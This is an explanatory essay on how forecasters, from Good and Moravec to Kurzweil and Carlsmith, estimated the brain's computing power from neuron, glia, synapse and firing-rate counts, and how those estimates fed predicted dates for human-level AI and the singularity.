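# The brain as a computer and the singularity: the claims and the evidence from neuroscience

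## What is being claimed, and which cells are involved?

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machines more intelligent than people drive change too fast to foresee. People who expect it have often tried to predict when it will happen by comparing computers with the human brain. They estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, then extend the trend in computing power per dollar to find the year when an affordable computer would match that rate.

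In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the sum in about its simplest form. He took 100 billion neurons (the brain cells that send electrical pulses), gave each one 1,000 connections to other neurons, and let each connection perform 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

On his trend line, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. Kurzweil knew that the inputs were rough, but he argued that this hardly mattered because computing power was growing so fast that a hundredfold error would move the date by only about six years.

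Later writers mostly make this estimate in FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put a V100, a chip that then cost about $10,000, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If each of Kurzweil's calculations counts as one FLOP, 200 such chips match his estimate for the brain. Carlsmith asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the same tasks as the brain, so the comparison doesn't assume that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. He also warns that FLOP/s is one resource among several, since a processor sits idle if memory cannot hold the data or deliver it in time.

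### The four steps

Getting from that multiplication to a singularity takes four steps, and it is quite possible to accept some and reject others.

1. Computability: what the brain does to produce intelligence can be computed.
2. Countability: the computing needed can be estimated from neurons and synapses, the junctions between neurons.
3. Hardware to ability: human-level machines follow once hardware reaches that amount.
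4. Self-acceleration: such machines then speed up their own improvement.

In a 2008 roadmap for emulating whole brains, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give a careful version of the computability step. In their version, a computer could in principle work out everything the brain does that affects behaviour. Evidence against this would be a brain process that affects behaviour and that no algorithm can reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose believes there is one, and that it involves quantum effects. The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *The Singularity* (2010) that engineers might then build machines that use the same process. Discovering that the brain has more working parts than anyone thought would not be evidence against the claim, as long as the extra parts follow computable rules. A computer could model them too, though the model would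 need more computing power.

So most findings of that sort bear on countability. The argument depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, the finer workings underneath matter only through a few summary quantities. Computers have scale separation, so one machine can imitate another by tracking bits and ignoring the currents in the circuits. Nobody can predict the large swirls in a turbulent fluid while ignoring the small ones, because turbulent fluids lack it. Kurzweil placed this level at the connection between neurons and wrote that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive.

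Neuroscience can test that. An experiment counts against Kurzweil's line if something other than ordinary signals at synapses changes behaviour in a way that a simple model of a synapse cannot account for. It counts in favour if a simplified model of some piece of nervous tissue does what the tissue does. Sandberg and Bostrom propose this kind of trial, with small subsystems emulated at several levels of detail. An omission might also only make the total too low. At Kurzweil's growth rate, a tenfold shortfall would delay the forecast by about three years, which is a problem for the forecast but does little to refute it.

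Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design. Chalmers thinks software is the bigger bottleneck, so hardware trends are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A computer able to run a human-level system could therefore be far too weak to produce one. The evidence on this step comes mainly from what people have managed to build with a given amount of computing, and less directly from what neuroscience reveals about how brains learn.

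The last step goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called this proposed process an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers calls the process itself the "singularity", but it is clearer to keep that word for the predicted result. Researchers can't test this step by counting brain cells; they need to find out whether machines actually speed up the research that improves them, and whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder.

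If the estimate of the brain's computing power failed, that would not rule out human-level machines. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. A sound estimate would show how much computing is enough, given the right software, but less might also be enough.

### Intelligence and consciousness

In this argument, intelligence means what a system can do. Carlsmith treats a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a system might be given a description of a complex software problem and have to return, within an hour, code that solves it. Consciousness concerns whether the system feels anything while it works.

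The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could emulate a human brain and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute in his singularity argument by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. In the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom similarly distinguish an emulation that could hold a human job from one that has subjective experience. Only the second requires the philosophical assumption that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

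Evidence about consciousness often turns up in arguments about what computers can do, and vice versa. If a drug that acted only on astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell, abolished awareness, that would be an important fact about human consciousness, but it would not show that a computer with nothing like astrocytes could not write software or prove theorems. A computer's success at those tasks also would not settle whether it feels anything.

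### How neurons signal and learn

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most of its inputs, and a long fibre called the axon that carries its output. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Inputs push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly in what is called a spike, or action potential.

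The spike travels down the axon to its terminals, where it lets in calcium. The calcium can cause small sacs to release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the thin gap between the terminal and the next neuron. Receptors on the next neuron bind the neurotransmitter and open channels, which makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. The terminal, the gap and the receiving patch of membrane together make up the synapse.

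Modellers commonly reduce all this to a single number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which represents how much one spike is expected to affect the receiving neuron. Carlsmith describes how the weight changes over various timescales, depending on the past activity of the two neurons. This process, called synaptic plasticity, is the usual explanation of how learning alters the brain. Neurons can also change how readily they respond to their inputs, and synapses grow and disappear.

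People count synapses because, if a weight captures what matters about a synapse, handling one spike there takes little more than adding a number to a running total. The number of synapses multiplied by the signals each receives per second then looks like a fair measure of the computation. This basic count does not by itself include the work of changing the weights or the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as norepinephrine that alter how whole groups of cells respond.

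### The other cells

The brain contains neurons and glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system, which researchers have regarded as playing a supporting role. According to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, researchers have studied neurons more than glia because neurons' electrical activity correlates well with higher brain functions.

Astrocytes are branching cells that wrap around synapses and blood vessels. In the textbook account, they hold neurons in place, supply them with nutrients and regulate the surrounding fluid. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. Their precursors divide and mature into new oligodendrocytes. Microglia are the brain's resident immune cells, which swallow debris and invaders. They make up about a tenth of the cells in the central nervous system, according to *The Networking Brain*.

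Researchers disagree about how much glia contribute to the brain's computation. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, a reference page for forecasters, says that neurons and synapses probably account for most of the computationally interesting behaviour, because glial signals are much slower than spikes. Pinto-Duarte, Bogue and colleagues (2025), in *Conservation of glial density and cell-type ratios within a brain region*, say that astrocytes take part in processes including synaptic transmission and plasticity, and conclude that a circuit's function depends as much on its glia as on its neurons. They counted cells in several brain regions across mammals and found that each region has its own density and mix of glia, which are conserved from species to species. This is good evidence that glia and neurons evolved in step, but it doesn't establish their conclusion about function on its own,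 because the counts would be the same whether glia feed the neurons or compute alongside them.

### How many cells there are

For about half a century, the standard figures for the human brain were 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists that Suzana Herculano-Houzel ran with her colleague Roberto Lent in 2007. Most believed these figures, and none could cite an original source for them. Lent recalls in IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have* that he had already published a textbook titled *One Hundred Billion Neurons* when a postdoc in the lab asked him what the evidence for that number was.

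Their group counts cells by breaking up preserved brain tissue in a detergent solution that destroys the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, so that each nucleus stands for one cell. As Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* describes the next steps, an antibody sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and a fluorescent label makes those nuclei glow green. The researchers shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count the green ones in small samples, and scale up to the whole volume. Subtracting the neurons from the total number of cells gives the number of other cells. In 2009 the group reported that four men's brains contained an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion non-neuronal cells. The method gives results similar to counts in tissue slices.

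The ten-to-one ratio of glia to neurons is wrong. Holger Hydén asserted it in the 1960s without experimental support, probably generalising from a part of the brainstem where glia do heavily outnumber neurons. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, attributes its persistence partly to Eric Kandel's *Principles of Neural Science*, which repeated it through numerous editions. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) reviewed 150 years of counts in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* and found that studies of tissue slices had supported a ratio of about one to one all along. The newer method puts the ratio slightly below one, because some of the non-neuronal cells it counts belong to blood vessels. The ten-to-one figure therefore can't be used to argue that glia must multiply the brain's computing power, though they might still matter a great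 deal because of what they do.

The ratio of glial cells to neurons varies widely between brain regions. Herculano-Houzel cites about 17 glial cells per neuron in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and fewer than two in the grey matter of the cerebral cortex. In the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, neurons outnumber glia by at least 25 to one. According to the Harvard database BioNumbers, the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, 80 per cent of the total, in a tenth of the brain's mass. The cortex has 82 per cent of the mass and 19 per cent of the neurons.

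A recent recount is consistent with this. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) identified more than 13,000 human cells one by one in three-dimensional images of tissue from three people. They found 1.5 glia per neuron, or 2.3 non-neuronal cells per neuron when they included the cells of blood vessels. The count covers only one area of cortex, so it doesn't change the estimated ratio for the whole brain.

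The widely quoted figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it is an average from only four brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he could find used the same technique on five elderly women and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers brain weight, age, sex and undetected errors in the procedure as possible explanations, but none clearly accounts for the difference.

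This uncertainty barely changes the predicted date of the singularity, though. The range from 61 to 99 billion neurons spans a factor of 1.6, which would shift the date by less than a year at the pace of progress Kurzweil assumes. His figure of 1,000 connections per neuron is more questionable. It is close to the average that AI Impacts gives, but the number varies widely between neurons. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each, while a single Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have as many as 200,000.

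## How did counts of neurons and synapses come to date the singularity?

The multiplication that Kurzweil published in 2001 combined two ideas with separate histories. One is that the brain is a computing device whose capacity can be estimated. The other is Good's argument that a machine able to design machines would start a runaway improvement, which didn't require measuring the brain. From the 1970s onwards, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others estimated the brain's capacity, plotted the falling price of computing, and used the trend to predict the year when computers would match the brain.

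### Neurons as logic, and the first numbers

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not. A logical statement is likewise either true or false, so they could treat "this neuron fires" as a statement and describe a whole network in logical notation. For instance, a neuron that fires only when both of its inputs fire computes "and". They found that logic could describe the behaviour of every such network, with some additional logical tools for networks containing loops. They also found that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, some network behaves as the expression describes.

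McCulloch and Pitts also argued that many details of physiology make no difference. For a network built on one set of assumptions about neurons, there is often another, built on different assumptions, that gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. This supports the computability step and hints at the scale separation that the countability step needs. But they proved it for idealised neurons, and the proof could not show how closely real neurons resemble them.

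Alan Turing made some early estimates of memory capacity. In a lecture on the ACE, a computer he had designed, he put the capacity of the human brain at about 10¹⁰ binary digits, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*. The ACE would hold about 200,000. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing guessed that a machine with about 10⁹ binary digits of memory, or 125 megabytes, could imitate a person well in typed conversation. He expected that in about fifty years, an average questioner would mistake such a machine for a person at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. He thought the main difficulty would be writing the program, which he estimated might take sixty people fifty years.

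John von Neumann, who had set out the basic design of the modern computer, took the comparison further in lectures he did not live to finish. In *The Computer & the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) compared neurons with artificial components for size, speed and energy use, and estimated the memory of the nervous system at about 10²⁰ bits. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, points out that this figure is an estimate of all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, so it is almost certainly too high for what a person remembers.

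Much of von Neumann's book is about how the brain differs from a computer. He concluded that the nervous system's notation is statistical, not digital, because it represents a value roughly by how often pulses arrive, which makes its arithmetic imprecise. The brain also gets its results in far fewer successive steps than a computer. An early discussion of artificial neural networks, reproduced in Language Log's *Brain Wars*, credits him with this point and adds that a digital program might need millions of successive steps. The book's closing heading states that the brain's language is not the language of mathematics.

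In his foreword to the 2012 edition of *The Computer and the Brain*, Kurzweil credits von Neumann with defining the "essential equivalence" of brain and computer, while granting that von Neumann acknowledged deep structural differences. The equivalence comes from Turing's work on universal machines, and it means that one machine can imitate another given enough time and memory. It doesn't establish how much time and memory are needed, and nobody can forecast a date for the singularity without knowing that.

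### Good's argument needs no synapse count

Good (1962), who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably build one with that of a baby, and for a little more, "the baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively. Good's guess for all this was 1978.

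He mentioned the human cortex's some ten billion neurons only to explain why he expected the machine to be so expensive. He added that he might have overestimated the cost, because future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called the machine that sets off the intelligence explosion "ultraintelligent", and by definition it designs machines far better than any person can. The argument uses no number of neurons, synapses or operations, and it would work equally well if the first such machine had a thousandth of the brain's computing power or a thousand times as much.

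The argument does need the improvements to continue. Good's definition is enough to start the first round, but later rounds also require each machine to be capable enough to overcome whatever makes the next improvement harder. Good says only that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. He also has to get from a machine as clever as a person to one that is much cleverer. The British computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, then for double the cost it would probably be ultraintelligent, but he gave no calculation to support this.

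Much of the 1965 paper is nevertheless about neurons. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and he gave the longest section to a theory of how groups of neurons store and recall memories. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars each. He argued from the cortex's five billion neurons (his figure had halved in three years) and their thousands of synapses that the machine would need a huge number of parts working at once. But he qualified this by noting that neurons are unreliable and the brain makes up for it with redundancy, so a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than the brain performs. He was now less specific about the date. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end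 of the twentieth century, and presented this as an opinion.

### Why Moravec thought hardware set the pace

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how he came to predict when computers would reach a given level of power. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer judge distance from pairs of images, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that existing computers were already fast enough. McCarthy joked that the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought it needed more computing power, and he tried to work out how much more.

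His first answer, written up in 1974, was about 10¹² operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach that speed in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the decade nobody had offered to pay for this, and he now forecast that a supercomputer would reach it in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he raised the requirement to 10¹³ and predicted that a $10,000 computer would meet it by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later he had raised it to 10¹⁴, and he expected a $1,000 machine to meet it by about 2030.

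Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, while his predicted date moved more than forty years later. The larger estimate accounts for little of that delay, because computers gain a factor of a hundred in under seven years at the yearly doubling he saw in the 1990s. Most of the delay came from giving up on a giant project and waiting for the hardware to get cheap.

These dates are for hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gives a later date for ability. He pictures human skills as a landscape being flooded by rising computing power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected cheap machines to have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s, but he expected the flood to cover the last peaks "within another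 half century", or by about 2050.

Moravec uses the history of his own field to argue that hardware is the thing to watch. Computer scientists measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track a complicated patch of grey at 10, and follow a road at 100. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet AI researchers went on using machines of about 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his second book, Moravec explains that their budgets fell as fast as computing got cheaper, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 their computers sped up to several hundred MIPS, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

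Chess was the exception during the long stall, because computer companies lent their fastest machines to run chess programs for the publicity. The programs improved steadily for forty years. Moravec credits a few good ideas and, especially, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

This is good evidence that too little computing can hold a field back. It also counts against McCarthy's view, since researchers had thirty years to show that the right theory would work on a 1-MIPS machine. But it doesn't show that enough computing is sufficient by itself, because programmers were inventing new methods at the same time. Moravec himself describes how, as computers passed 100 MIPS, character-reading programs went from using hand-built descriptions of letter shapes to learning them from examples. Faster machines made that practical, but somebody still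 had to devise the learning programs.

His use of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is less convincing. Moravec estimated that it had a thirtieth of the brain's power. He calls it "plausible" that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and takes the match between the two figures as support for his estimate of the brain. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

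The predicted date depended on the assumed growth in computing as well as on the estimate for the brain. *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, a 1997 post, estimated that the brain was about a million times faster than a workstation, assuming 10¹³ synapses that each performed 100 calculations a second. If computer speed rose tenfold every decade, closing that gap would take sixty years. It would take twenty if speed rose as fast as computing power per dollar in Moravec's chart, which increased a thousandfold every decade.

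### Merkle and the missing software

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle relied more on the count itself. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he compared a count of synapses with estimates based on the retina and on the brain's energy supply, and estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. He said that hardware would "soon" exceed this, and mentioned an IBM machine due in 1991 that would perform 10¹² floating-point operations per second. He gave no year for human-level ability, and called the software "a major challenge".

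A critic, Thomas Donaldson, asked what such a number was supposed to signify. In the newsgroup post *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), Merkle answered mainly that hardware that could far outperform the brain was on its way. He agreed that people would also need the software and would have to know how to connect the parts, but wrote, "Both these problems will be solved". At worst, he argued, engineers could image a brain in molecular detail, work out what each small piece does, build equivalents, and join them in the same overall pattern without understanding why it works. He thought it more likely that AI researchers and neuroscientists would each solve part of the problem and combine what they had learned.

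In Merkle's fallback, engineers would copy the brain piece by piece, so the synapse count would be part of the specification as well as a measure of size. The copy would have to include everything that affects what the brain does. If the count left out some of those parts, both the total and the specification would be wrong.

### The condition on which Vinge's singularity fails

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its present meaning. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first published attempt at the subject. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled von Neumann using the word earlier, when he said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993) quotes this remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thinks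 von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considers greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity.

He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the trend in hardware. He expected the singularity to follow shortly afterwards. Like Merkle, he expected trouble with software, involving "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought machines would have to become substantially more powerful than the brain before one became self-aware. He also described routes that involve no artificial brain. People and computers working closely together might become superhuman, which he considered probably much easier to achieve than pure AI.

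Vinge then asked what could prevent the singularity. At a 1992 workshop run by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, citing work that included a model in which the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside a cell, also computes. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the hardware of the day might be too weak by a factor of ten billion, and "we might never see a Singularity".

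A ten-billion-fold shortfall would only delay the singularity. It amounts to about 33 doublings, so if computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would make it up in 33 to 50 years, or between about 2025 and 2042. Vinge gets from "late" to "never" by also assuming that each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and that engineers can keep up only by handing more of the work to machines. If machines never became capable enough to do that work, hardware would level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful computers that nobody could improve further.

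Neuroscientists could therefore show that the first half of Vinge's condition holds by finding an enormous amount of computation inside neurons. They couldn't show the second half, which concerns engineering. Vinge writes only about neurons, but the same reasoning would apply to glia if they did enough computation. His condition also involves a factor of ten billion, and correcting an omission that doubled the count or raised it tenfold would add far less than that.

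Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, considers some smaller omissions and dismisses them. In a note he grants that some signals pass between nerve cells without crossing a synapse, and that neurons combine their inputs over time in complicated ways. He says the balance of neurotransmitters is crucial to a working brain but holds insignificant information compared with the structure of the synapses. Even if his upper figure were ten times too low, the date would move by only three to five years. He does not mention glia in the note, and he does not say how he judged the information content of what he left out.

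### Learning from the brain, and the dates 2029 and 2045

Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure is Moravec's, and the higher one comes from counting synapses. He predicted that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use such machines.

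For software, Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the brain's learning rules and the rough wiring a newborn starts with, not for a copy of a whole brain. The machine could then learn from cameras, microphones and conversation, as a child does. He argued that the cortex is flexible enough for this, rather than relying on a separate, intricate inherited circuit for every mental skill. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

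These experiments show that one piece of cortex can do another's work. They support the idea that a general method of learning exists, but they provide little evidence about how complicated it is, because the cortex that received the rerouted input still had all its usual cells and chemistry.

In his abstract, Bostrom promised to make the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He added in a 2008 postscript that this was not a forecast and that, all things considered, he put the chance of it happening by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. He had less doubt about what would follow human-level AI. Machines would help to build better machines, as Good had said, and could copy skills from one to another without repeating the training. Faster processors would make them think faster, even with no new software. Unlike Good's argument, this last point depends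 on hardware continuing to improve.

Kurzweil's dates are the most famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's capacity by around 2020 and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He later bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test, a version of Turing's typed conversation, by the end of 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he dated the singularity to 2045, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the 2029 and 2045 dates.

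Kurzweil put the second date sixteen years after the first because he did not derive it from Good's argument alone. He extended the hardware trend until the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He therefore used the brain estimate twice, for the hardware date and again for 2045. Vinge did not need it a second time, because he expected the singularity soon after the first superhuman machine.

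| Forecast | Hardware to match the brain | Human-level ability | Superhuman intelligence or singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | No date | No separate date | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | No date | No separate date | Before 2001, more probably than not |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 | – | – |
| Merkle, 1989 | "Soon" | No date | No date |
| Vinge, 1993 | Accepts no single date | No separate date | 2005 to 2030 |
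| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s, in cheap machines | By about 2050 | – |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2004 to 2024, in the best supercomputers | No separate date | By 2033, as a possibility |
| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2024 | About 2020, for $1,000 | 2029 | 2045 |

Moravec leaves more than twice as much time as Kurzweil between the arrival of powerful enough hardware and the arrival of human-level ability. This gap is roughly the time each allows for developing the software. Kurzweil expected much of the software to come from brain scans, and in his 2012 foreword to von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* he still wrote of "accelerating gains" in reverse-engineering human thinking, a claim that neuroscientists have disputed.

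Moravec used the brain only as a yardstick. He took the computing that robot vision programs need to match the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain. His figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second comes to about 1,000 per second for each neuron, which he says is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was thinking instead of efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time, using whatever methods work.

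Evidence about astrocytes therefore affects each argument differently. If astrocytes compute, a count of synapses has missed something, and Kurzweil's total should go up. Moravec's starting point would not change, because he asked what it takes to do the retina's job, whichever cells do it. His estimate for the whole brain would be too low only if other parts of the brain did much more computing for their size than the retina does. If astrocytes help to control learning, Bostrom's plan would be harder to carry out, because the rules he hoped to borrow would involve more than neurons and synapses. Neither finding would affect Good's argument.

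## How is the brain's computing power estimated, and how firm are the figures?

Kurzweil counted synapses and Moravec scaled up from the retina, and most later estimates of the brain's computing power use one of these two methods. Carlsmith reviewed both in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people at various tasks. He added a third method, based on the brain's energy supply, and briefly discussed a fourth, based on how fast the brain moves information. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and published notes of the conversations with their approval.

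### Counting spikes at synapses

Anyone who counts synapses is assuming that a process inside a brain cell affects what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can then leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The unit of work is one spike arriving at one synapse. Carlsmith's low and high versions of the sum are:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ FLOP/s

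10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs per spike = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, visible only with an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death. AI Impacts starts its estimate from the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. About 20 billion neurons there have an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in total. The neocortex takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume and uses 44 per cent of its energy. Scaling up by volume gives 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain, and scaling up by energy gives 3.2 × 10¹⁴. It is a large assumption that synapses are distributed in proportion to either one, and AI Impacts knows of no convincing figures for their density outside the cortex. The higher figure of 7 × 10¹⁴, which used to appear on Wikipedia, seems to be a mistake,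 because it applies the neocortex's average of 7,000 synapses to every neuron in the brain.

The low estimate of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high estimate of 100 allows for more complex effects. For instance, the channels that a spike opens take time to close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for following a synapse's response over 20 milliseconds. Synapses are also unreliable, and the chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter at a given release site varies from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. A computer can imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers. The arithmetic need not be very precise either, because estimates of how much information a synapse's strength holds run from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, while a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

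The estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes to process. The biology is the same in both cases, so this part of the total depends on how the simulation is programmed.

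A full model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, although the most detailed models of single neurons need far more. For learning, a simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side takes perhaps three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and a learning step takes about as much computation as running the network once. New synapses grow too rarely to add much. But neuroscientists don't agree on what rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith treats learning as one of his larger uncertainties.

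He gives nearly the same range for synapses, firing and learning, but this agreement means less than it seems to because he did not estimate the three separately. He started with one FLOP per spike and checked how much a hundredfold margin would cover.

### How often neurons fire

Published figures vary more for the firing rate than for the other two inputs. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show averages between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are close to silent.

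Energy use provides a check on firing rates that doesn't depend on which cells an electrode happens to find. Each spike uses energy because the cell has to pump ions back out afterwards. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie (2003), whose figures Carlsmith relies on heavily, estimated that the human cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, every minute. About 13 per cent of this goes to spikes, and a single spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules. The cortex can therefore sustain about three billion spikes a second, or an average of one per neuron every six seconds (0.16 per second).

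Lennie then chose values that all understated the energy a spike uses, and the estimated rate rose only to 0.94 spikes a second per neuron. At 1.8, the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 it would need more than the whole body uses.

In an earlier energy budget, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) calculated how rodent grey matter divides up its energy when neurons fire four times a second on average. They assumed this rate rather than taking it from measurements in people. Lennie's figures imply that human cortical neurons don't have enough energy to sustain it.

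Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second and gives the energy estimates the most weight. The experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. If the true average is 10, the top of his range rises to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but then Lennie's estimate must be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Lennie's figures are for the cortex, which has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, though probably most of its synapses. A neuron with more synapses uses more energy for each spike, so the brain may not have enough energy for both the highest synapse counts and the highest firing rates.

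### Why Kurzweil's totals are higher

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 (bits) | About 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
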